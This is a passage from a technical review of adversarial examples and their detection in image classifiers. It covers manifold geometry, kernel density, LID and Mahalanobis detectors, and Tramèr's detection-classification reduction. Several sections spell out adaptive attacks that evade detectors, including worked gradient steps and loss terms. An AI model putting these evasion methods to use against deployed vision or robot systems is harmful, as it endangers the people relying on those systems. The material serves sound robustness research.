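They also measured how much harder an attack becomes if it has to stay on the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Changing each number in the code slightly gives the directions along the manifold. They then ran three versions of PGD: one unrestricted, one with every step confined to directions across the manifold, and one with every step confined to directions along it.

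| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Distance needed across only, compared with unrestricted | 103% | 101% | 102% |
| Distance needed along only, compared with unrestricted | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Along only, if the gradient pointed in a random direction | 700% | 490% | 648% |

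The last row is the baseline for a roughly linear classifier with a random gradient. A random direction in n dimensions has only about √(k/n) of its length along a k-dimensional surface, so staying on the surface would multiply the distance by √(n/k). CIFAR-10 is the only one of the three datasets where the network is more sensitive to off-manifold directions than chance would predict. The right angle on FONTS should also be compared with chance. Its letters have 784 pixels but vary in only six transformation settings, so a random perturbation would have only about 9% of its length along the manifold.

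Ordinary attacks leave the manifold largely because nearly every direction leads off it. Measurements by Salvatore and colleagues are consistent with this. They started from images of random noise and changed each one until a network gave it at least 90% confidence for a chosen class. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of the class on the same measure. Starting from noise favours a high figure, but the result also shows that the region a network classifies as "cat", for example, comes close to almost any point in the space. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, but even the most robust networks' regions had far more dimensions than natural images.

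### Errors on the manifold itself

A classifier can also make mistakes on inputs that lie on the manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3, so the data manifold is known exactly. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

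They then ran PGD but moved the point back onto its original sphere after each step, so every candidate was a legitimate input with an unchanged label. The attack still found errors, and the nearest it found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

The reason is that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Even if a network's errors all sit in one compact cap around a pole, a cap containing a small share of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, and so comes near most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of

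Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. In 500 dimensions, this gives about 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.21 at 99.9999%. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance.

This disproves the general claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but it is weaker evidence about photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, so only one direction leads off it, and when Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. On handwritten digits, they constructed an error set that covers 1% of images and lies 6.59 away on average, compared with 1.3 for a real network with 0.7% errors. The geometry of those images therefore does not force errors to be as close as the real network's.

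Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in more realistic data. They counted an altered image as an error only if its true label was still the most probable one, so a 5 redrawn as a 6 didn't qualify. On FONTS they changed the transformation settings, and on other data sets they changed the codes of a generative model trained on a single class. The attacker maximised the loss while keeping changes to the settings or codes small, then generated the image. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as a digit 8 losing its tail.

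These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. When the researchers increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, while the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search, so any classifier with test errors is likely to have some.

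It is less clear how on-manifold adversarial examples compare with off-manifold ones on natural images. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher attack rates for its approximately on-manifold examples than for off-manifold ones, the opposite of what Shamir and colleagues' distances suggest. Both results depend on an approximate manifold, and the 2022 paper notes that true on-manifold examples are hard to obtain.

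### Measuring the distance

Likelihood fails a basic test as a measure of how far an input is from the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where lower means more likely. Over 3,072 dimensions, the model favoured the house numbers by about 3,300 bits, although they were unlike anything in the training set.

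A PixelCNN, the type of model used in Song and colleagues' test, showed the same effect, as did a third type of generative model. The test rejects only images with unusually low likelihood, so it would accept the house-number images.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes this to the difference between density and probability. A model can assign a very high density to a region so thin that it would almost never generate an image there. The paper finds that the effect arises only when the foreign images are simpler than the training images, meaning they have a lower intrinsic dimension. This would also explain why likelihood is good at flagging noise, which makes an image more complicated.

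Distance to a learned surface can also fail to reveal an attack, because clean images may already lie much farther from the surface than the length of the perturbation. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the average clean image was 7.88 from its own reconstruction, while the adversarial perturbations were only about 0.30 long. A perturbation at right angles to that gap would increase the distance only to about 7.886, too small a change for any threshold to separate clean from attacked images. Stutz and colleagues clearly separated the two on realistic data, but their calculation used the original image, and they point out that a detector could not do this.

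*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses artificial data with a known generator, on the grounds that it is too hard to tell whether a single image is on the manifold. Recent generative models may make this easier. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses the derivatives of a diffusion model to separate directions along the manifold from those across it, accurately enough to move disturbed images back towards the manifold during image generation. Its tests covered image generation and interpolation but not adversarial attacks.

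Large departures from the data manifold are already measurable. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that a second network recognised only about 49% of them, while the attacked network kept its original answer with nearly full confidence. Two detectors based on the network's output flagged none of these images, but one that measures distance among the network's internal features flagged all of them at a threshold set for 5% false positives. However, the changes were up to 16 in l2 distance, about nine times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

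### Whether an attacker can stay close enough

The claim that an attacker cannot avoid looking abnormal has the least support. Borji's feature-distance detector had caught every image, but it failed once the attack took it into account, and the attack remained just as successful. PixelDefend's purifier, which moves images back towards high likelihood, fell to 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it at a budget of 0.031, although its designers had reported 46%.

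*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) splits the expected loss under attack into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part, and argues that the off-manifold part is negligible because the data almost never fall off the manifold. That assumption is reasonable for natural inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that lie off it.

Attackers also have a reason to stay near the manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) reports that ordinary perturbations are mostly off-manifold, consistent with earlier evidence. It argues that the off-manifold part exploits quirks of the network used to build the attack and so transfers poorly to other networks. The paper's method adds a step such as resizing or coarser rounding to the attack loop, which suppresses much of this part while keeping the perturbation within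 budget. These operations only approximate a return to the manifold, so they reduce the departure without eliminating it.

Attackers have more freedom without a pixel budget. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards the region where two classes meet and generates natural-looking images that classifiers get wrong. In the paper's plots of image features, these images cluster between the true class and the target class.

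Adversarial training may further weaken the signal available to detectors that look for off-manifold inputs. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary, so the remaining adversarial examples lie closer to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that this training deepens the dimples in the boundary, so crossing it at right angles to the manifold takes a longer step and the best attack direction turns partly along the manifold.

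## Detecting inputs that lie far from the training data

A detector can use the manifold idea without ever finding the manifold. It only needs a number that is usually low for natural inputs and high for inputs unlike them. Most detectors of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Run clean training images through the classifier and store the activations of one or more hidden layers (the numbers that the neurons in those layers output).
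2. Choose a score that measures how unusual a new set of activations is compared with the stored ones.
3. Score some clean images that played no part in step 1, and set a threshold at which the detector rejects a tolerable share of them, such as 5%.
4. Score each new input, reject it if the score is above the threshold, and otherwise return the classifier's answer.

Designers prefer activations to pixels because distances between activations reflect image content more closely. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel and still produce similar activations in the last hidden layer.

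Step 3 needs fresh images because a detector fits the images it was built from better than new ones. Borji tested a distance detector that seemed to resist an adaptive attack, but it also rejected 77% of new clean images.

### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues proposed one of the earliest of these scores in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). Let a(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer for input x, let t be the class that the network predicts for x, and let Xₜ be the training images of that class. The kernel density score is

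KD(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖a(x) − a(s)‖² / σ²), summed over all s in Xₜ.

Each training image adds an amount to the score that depends on its distance from the new input. An image at a distance of σ adds 0.37, one at 2σ adds 0.018 and one at 3σ adds only 0.0001, so the score mostly reflects how many training images are close by. The detector rejects inputs whose score falls below a threshold. If an attacker has changed a picture of a cat so that the network classifies it as a dog, the detector compares it with the training images of dogs. The picture's activations may have crossed the decision boundary but still be outside the region where dogs' activations normally lie.

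The same paper proposed a second score based on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. The detector runs the network many times with different neurons off and measures how much the output varies. Adversarial examples are expected to give less stable outputs than clean images.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the data vary in around a given point. If the data fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of data points within distance r of that point is proportional to rᵈ. Doubling r doubles the count when d = 1 and multiplies it by about 1,000 when d = 10. So in a high-dimensional region, a point's nearest neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance from it.

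Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) turned this into a detector in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They take a random batch of clean images, find the k whose activations are closest to those of x, and sort their distances as r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₖ. The estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ], summed over i from 1 to k.

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm of each distance divided by the largest is −0.59, and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and the LID is 12.5. Under the manifold hypothesis, a natural image has neighbours along only a few directions, while an image pushed off the surface has a higher LID because clean images lie at similar distances all around it.

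Ma and colleagues compute the score at every layer and feed the scores into a logistic regression, a simple model that weights them and outputs a probability. They train it on clean, noisy and adversarial images, so the defender needs examples of attacks in advance, and it may detect those attacks better than others.

### Mahalanobis distance

Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the activations of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix C, which records how much each activation varies within a class and how strongly activations vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

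M(x) = min over c of (a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes a step count for less in directions where clean images vary a lot and for more where they hardly vary.

Suppose the last hidden layer has only two activations. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (6, 6). Within each class, both activations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. For an input that differs from a class mean by (u, v), the formula becomes

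(u² + v² − 1.6uv) / 0.36.

| Activations | Straight-line distance to the cat mean | Score against cats | Score against dogs | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.4 | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

If the clouds are bell-shaped, 95% of clean cats score below 5.99 against their own mean. A detector with that threshold accepts the first input and rejects the second, even though both are the same straight-line distance from the cat mean. At (2, −2) the two activations have moved in opposite directions, which rarely happens with clean cats.

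An attacker can use the same arithmetic. At (2, −2) the gradient of the score is (20, −20), so lowering the first activation and raising the second reduces the score fastest. Moving each by 1.3 gives (0.7, −0.7), which scores 4.9, and the detector accepts it. In a real network the attacker has to change the activations by changing the pixels, but can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels by backpropagation.

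Lee and colleagues also compute the distance at several layers and combine the results with a logistic regression. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that one shared covariance matrix ignores differences between classes and that a few corrupted images can distort an ordinary covariance estimate. They give each class its own matrix and use estimators that give outliers less weight. A shared matrix is easier to estimate, though, because it pools images from all classes. The covariance matrix for a layer with 512 activations has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

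### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. Three were extra neural networks trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Three used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Two were statistical tests, one of them based on kernel density. Of the last two, one used the dropout score and the other slightly blurred the image before classification.

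Their basic attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a wrong class t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ),

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i before it converts scores into probabilities. The second term falls as class t overtakes its closest rival, and stops falling once t leads by a margin κ. The constant c balances the two terms. There is no fixed budget, so a good defence shows up as a larger average distance between original and adversarial images.

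For detectors that were neural networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra output:

Z_extra(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max over i of Zᵢ(x),

where D(x) is positive when the detector would reject the input. If the top class scores 10 and D is 0.2, the extra output is 12 and wins. If D is −0.3, the extra output is 7 and the top class wins. Any adversarial example that makes this merged network choose class t therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector together. For kernel density, they added the penalty max(−log KD(x′) − τ, 0), which disappears once the density is typical of clean images.

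The tests used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and attackers with three levels of knowledge. Some attackers ignored the detector, some had full access to it, and some knew the method but not the trained parameters. Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers had reported, even against attackers who ignored them. Attackers with full access defeated all ten. Five detectors gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two worked only on simple data.

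Kernel density was useful on MNIST and close to useless on CIFAR-10, where an adversarial image often had a higher density than the original. Carlini and Wagner traced some of the success of principal component analysis to a quirk of MNIST, whose border pixels are almost always black, so any change there stands out. The extra neural networks did worst, because an attacker can fool them as easily as the classifier.

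The dropout score was the hardest to evade. Carlini and Wagner overcame its randomness by fooling many random versions of the network at once. Their attack almost always succeeded, but it needed visibly larger changes to the input than attacks on the other detectors did.

### Later scores under adaptive attack

LID appeared after this study, and Athalye and colleagues tested it within months. They reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% with the LID detector in place, at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They did not have to attack the LID score, because the detector accepted examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence as normal.

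The Mahalanobis score looked effective for longer than other detection scores. In Borji's tests on a CIFAR-10 network, a Mahalanobis detector with a 5% false-positive rate caught 98% of PGD examples that were not designed to evade it. It also flagged all of Borji's heavily altered images, which had large, clearly visible changes but which the network still classified correctly.

Borji then included the detector in the attack, minimising the classifier's loss on the original label plus λ times the Mahalanobis distance, while keeping the l2 change at about 12. With λ at only 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The network kept its label on at least 99% of images for every λ up to 0.02. A second detector, fitted on separate data, also caught none of the attack images. An attacker therefore needs to know only that a detector of this kind is in use, not its parameters.

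This evidence doesn't transfer directly to ordinary adversarial examples. Borji's attacker must keep a minimum distance but has no maximum, and it doesn't need to change the label, so it has far more freedom than an attacker limited to 8/255. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested attacks within 8/255 on a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between activations. The detector missed 100% of the examples that fooled the classifier on CIFAR-10, 97% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 99.7% on STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.55%, meaning it scored almost every adversarial image as more normal than almost every clean one.

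### GeoDetect

Several papers from 2026 report distance detectors that survive adaptive attack. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the three scores above, and the average distance to the k nearest clean examples (k-NN), to vision-language models. These models convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the embeddings of a picture and its caption are close together. Against oblivious attacks within 8/255, the best scores reach an AUC of at least 99% on many tests.

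The theory assumes the attacker moves embeddings as far as possible from the clean distribution, then proves that embeddings far enough from the manifold are also farther from clean examples on average. It does not cover an attacker who limits this distance to avoid detection.

The adaptive attack subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from the attack objective. The detector draws its comparison images at random, so the attack computes the score against a different batch of clean images. The table shows the AUC on two sets of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO, for three models, ALBEF and two versions of CLIP.

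| Score | Model | Data | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | CLIP, convolutional | Flickr30k | 99.99% | 67.82% |
| k-NN | ALBEF | Flickr30k | 99.75% | 51.38% |
| LID | CLIP, transformer | Flickr30k | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| LID | CLIP, transformer | COCO | 99.98% | 83.82% |
| LID | ALBEF, attack on joint image-text layers | Flickr30k | 74.26% | 89.83% |

The k-NN rows are inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that GeoDetect stays robust. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 68% means catching about 16% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. An AUC near 50% is about as good as random guessing.

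The LID results are harder to interpret. In the last row, the AUC rose by more than 15 points when the attack knew the detector, although such an attack should never be easier to catch than one that ignores it. The paper changed the batch size and the number of neighbours between the two tests for ALBEF, which may account for part of the rise. It also used the same weight of 0.1 for every score and model, although k-NN distances and LID values have quite different scales. A serious attacker would tune the weight each time. The paper also tried the selective method, which drops the weight, and reports that GeoDetect stayed robust. Given the results above, the k-NN claim has failed, and the LID claim needs testing against a better attack before anyone relies on it.

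### USAD

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of inputs instead of single images. It compares a batch of recent queries with a reference set of clean images, using two properties of the classifier's last-layer activations: how widely they spread across the batch, and how much each image's activations vary across 200 copies with slight random noise added. The test then reshuffles the reference and query images many times and raises an alarm if the original two sets differ more than the reshuffled sets do in about 95% of cases. If clean queries come from the same distribution as the reference set, this provably caps the chance of a false alarm on a clean batch at 5%. On a newer collection of clean images in the CIFAR-10 style, tests using each property separately raised alarms on about 8% and 10% of batches.

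The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the detection rate depends on the attack. With ten adversarial images with perturbations of size 4/255, USAD raised an alarm every time when the attack didn't target the detector, and 82% of the time when PGD was also used to reduce the test statistic. With 20 images, it detected this adaptive attack 99.8% of the time.

That attack was weak. It took five steps, each a fifth of the budget, so a search that started near one edge of the allowed range could not reach the other. Its objective subtracted the statistic from the classifier's loss without weighting the two terms. The results also look odd, because attacking the two properties separately cut detection to 19% and 39% at ten images, but attacking the combined test left it at 82%. An easy check would have been to run the combined test on the examples built against each property.

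Zhou and colleagues also ran a stronger attack, a 200-step version of Carlini and Wagner's with an added term for evading the detector. USAD flagged 45% of batches of 50 images, compared with every batch of that size under adaptive PGD. The average l2 change was 0.072, about a seventh of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Smaller changes are harder to detect, which partly explains the lower rate, but the attacker also had plenty of budget left. The weights in this attack were also fixed, and tuning them might lower the detection rate further, so 45% is best read as an upper limit on that rate.

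An attacker's images are also harder to detect when they are mixed with clean images from ordinary users. USAD raised an alarm on 35% of 50-image batches when 20% of the images were adversarial, with perturbations of 4/255. It raised an alarm on only 11% of 1,000-image batches when 2% were adversarial, even with perturbations of 8/255. Zhou and colleagues present the test as a monitor that triggers other defences, which is a more modest and reasonable role than filtering single images.

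### A denoiser check for world models

Some robot controllers contain a world model, a network that predicts the next few moments from the current camera image, and plan with its predictions. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) slightly alter the camera image to corrupt these predictions. They measure the corruption as one minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack, so 0 means no change.

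The detector uses the world model's denoiser, the part that turns noise into a plausible future. It adds a little noise to the predicted frames and measures how much the denoiser corrects them. The correction is small for natural futures and larger for corrupted ones. Against attacks not designed to evade the detector, the AUC was 0.89 at a budget of 0.1 and 1.00 at 0.2.

Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot avoid this check without giving up the attack, because corrupting the prediction means moving it off the manifold of natural futures. If that were right, the detector would escape the usual problem, in which the attacker has one goal for the classifier and a separate, compatible one for the detector. They tested it by adding λ times the detector's score to the attack's objective:

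| λ | Corruption | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

Corruption falls as the penalty rises, but the third row undermines the argument. At λ = 2 the attack keeps 56% of its original effect, and the detector does worse than chance. The remaining corruption is not trivial by the paper's own standards. The paper treats 0.135 as a strong result in its main experiment, about 60 times the effect of random noise of the same size, and in one check it counts a prediction as untrustworthy once corruption passes 0.1.

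The manifold argument also overlooks predictions that are wrong but look natural. A robot's model might predict that a cup stays where it is when it is about to fall, and nothing in such a scene would lead a denoiser to correct it. Chen and colleagues found that it was hard to steer a prediction towards a chosen, quite different scene, which supports part of their case. But an attacker who wants only some plausible wrong future has many to choose from. The test covered four penalty weights and four tasks, and did not measure whether the corruption that remained at λ = 2 made a robot fail. The claim that an attacker must give up the attack to evade detection remains unproven, and the results so far are evidence against it.

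### Signature-guided training

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train the detector against adaptive attacks from the start. They keep the classifier fixed and copy it to make a second network, the verifier. For each class, they pick up to 256 internal activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it. This pattern is the class's signature. During training, a seven-step PGD attack with perturbations of at most 8/255 searches for images that fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and match the target class's signature. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels.

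The method does not use the signatures at test time. The suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the class predicted by the classifier. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

The evaluation is the most careful of the four. The l-infinity attacks ran for 80 steps and the l2 attack for 160, all against the detector's own score. The researchers checked that the examples fooled the classifier and stayed within the perturbation limit. Two other l-infinity attacks that the verifier had not seen in training gave nearly the same results as PGD.

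| Data set | Successful attacks that passed, l-infinity 8/255 | Successful attacks that passed, l2 budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% |

The verifier does far better than the simple scores, which let through at least 97% of attacks, but more than half of the successful attacks still get past it. The l2 figures for CIFAR-10 look worse than they are, because a budget of 3.0 is six times the usual one. On the other hand, the attacker had to aim at a class chosen in advance. An attacker free to pick the easiest wrong class should do at least as well, so the l-infinity figures are a lower limit on the attacker's success. A stronger attack could only lower the share of attacks that the verifier stops.

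Removing the signatures lowered the share of PGD attacks that passed on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, so they were not the reason for the gain, though the verifier also became less accurate on clean images. Removing the training on adaptive attacks cut the AUC from about 82% to 1%. The full verifier labelled 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks. Adversarial training commonly causes this kind of loss, and the verifier is in effect a second, adversarially trained classifier.

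## Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

The link between a good detector and a robust classifier extends beyond that verifier. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust to changes of size ε/2.

### The construction and the proof

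A detector and the classifier behind it form one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every other input within distance ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images on which the system is robust.

The new classifier handles a possibly attacked input x̂ as follows:

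1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for any that the detector accepts, and return the label of the first one found.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted point x′ first, but

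d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and the detector labels every accepted point within ε of x correctly. The search therefore doesn't need to recover the original image. Any accepted point will do.

The classifier is thus robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, because it outputs the detector's label whenever the detector accepts the image.

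For example, suppose an input is a single number, a clean cat has the value 0, and ε is 8. The detector answers "cat" up to 2, rejects inputs above 2 and up to 8, and answers "dog" above 8. It is robust on this cat because every input from −8 to 8 gets either "cat" or a rejection. The new classifier is guaranteed to classify this cat correctly under changes of up to 4.

| Attacked input | Range searched | Accepted points in the range | Answer |
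|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, the detector accepts | | cat |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | cats from 0 to 2 | cat |
| 5 | 1 to 9 | cats from 1 to 2, dogs above 8 | depends on the search |
| 7 | 3 to 11 | dogs above 8 | dog |

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, but choosing the nearest valid message corrects only one.

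### The converse

A classifier that is robust at ε/2 also yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε, and the detector accepts the result x̂ with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂. One of these points is the midpoint between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at ε/2 on x.

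Midpoints always exist for the l-infinity and l2 norms. Tramèr states the converse for any distance measure, but the proof fails for some. If distance is the number of changed pixels, no image lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel.

This direction lowers clean accuracy. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 becomes a detector that is robust on 79% of images at 8/255, but the detector rejects or mislabels the other 21% even when they are unperturbed.

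### What the search costs

The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists and gives an exact procedure for it, but the search in step 2 usually makes that procedure impractical to run. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4 steps of 1/255 in each of 3,072 numbers, which allows about 10²⁹³¹ images. Gradient descent might quickly find an image the detector accepts, but with a deep network it isn't guaranteed to.

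Human vision already suggests that robust classifiers are possible, so a proof that one exists would not be surprising on its own. The construction is more informative because it builds the classifier from the trained detector, without changing the detector or using more training data. All the extra computation happens at inference.

Tramèr argues that today's classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and still do far worse on new ones. For one artificial task, other researchers proved that a more robust classifier needs more data, whatever the computing power. Nobody knows how to use unlimited computation at test time to make a classifier much more robust, so a claim to have built a detector that would make this possible is remarkable.

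A proven limit on classifiers carries over to detectors if it holds regardless of computing power. If no classifier can exceed some robust accuracy at a given budget, no detector with the same clean accuracy can exceed it at twice that budget. Tramèr's text gives the detector's limit at half the budget, which does not follow from the theorem.

### A plausibility test for published detectors

Suppose one paper reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and another reports a detector with 90% at 8/255. Readers would doubt the first claim, because the best comparable classifier had reached about 79% when Tramèr wrote. The second claim implies that such a classifier exists, even though it looks more modest. The implied classifier may need much more computing time.

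To test a real detector, Tramèr starts from 100% and subtracts the classifier's error on clean images, the detector's false-positive rate and the share of attacks it misses. The result is a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy with detection, because one image can count towards more than one of these errors. Tramèr then compares this bound with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the detector's perturbation budget.

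For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had 5% clean error, a 20% false-positive rate and a 19% miss rate against l2 changes of up to 4. Subtracting these from 100% gives 56%, so the detector would imply that a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy exists at an l2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that budget.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table lists seven of the 14, including the two that did not.

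| Detector | Data | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues (kernel density) | CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | l2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
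| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | l2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | l-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Raghuram and colleagues also reported at least 74% on MNIST for l2 changes of up to 8.9. This claim was clearly impossible, because 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often just submit a real image of another digit.

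Attacks had already defeated several of the 14 detectors, including the kernel density detector, which Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017. The test's results are therefore consistent with earlier breaks, but these cases don't show that it predicts new ones. Passing the test means only that a detector's claimed robustness is not extraordinary, and the detector may still fail against a better attack.

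Designers can reasonably object that they never claimed worst-case robustness. Most of the 14 papers measured detection of a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats those rates as estimates of performance against the strongest attack. A paper that claims only to detect PGD with certain settings does not contradict the theorem, but it also does not show that its detector defends against an attacker who can choose another method.

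The threshold rises as classifiers improve. The best network on RobustBench now has 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so claiming a higher figure for a detector at 16/255 implies a new record. *A Few Large Shifts* reports that its detector raises one adversarially trained classifier from 55.88% to 83.08% under the paper's own adaptive attack, and a much weaker one from 6.84% to 77.44%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the first result would exceed Tramèr's 79% and the second would nearly match it, even though the second classifier has almost no robustness of its own. Such gains need testing with independent attacks before anyone relies on them.

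Some claims can't be tested this way. An AUC, the main measure in *GeoDetect*, gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. The theorem doesn't apply directly to USAD, which raises alarms about batches rather than single images. It also doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker may change a block of neighbouring pixels at will, because the usual measure of patch size violates the triangle inequality used in the proof.

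Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison, since their accuracy figures are proven lower bounds. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The close match suggests that the factor of two describes current methods well, though Tramèr cautions that the reduction means less here. Unlimited computation plausibly helps with certificates, because it could check every point around an image.

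### How much the factor of two is worth

The theorem allows a detector to do better than a classifier at the same budget. At one point, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 79% at 4/255 and about 67% at 8/255. A detector at 8/255 could therefore have gained up to about 12 percentage points by rejecting inputs without implying a classifier that beat the record at 4/255.

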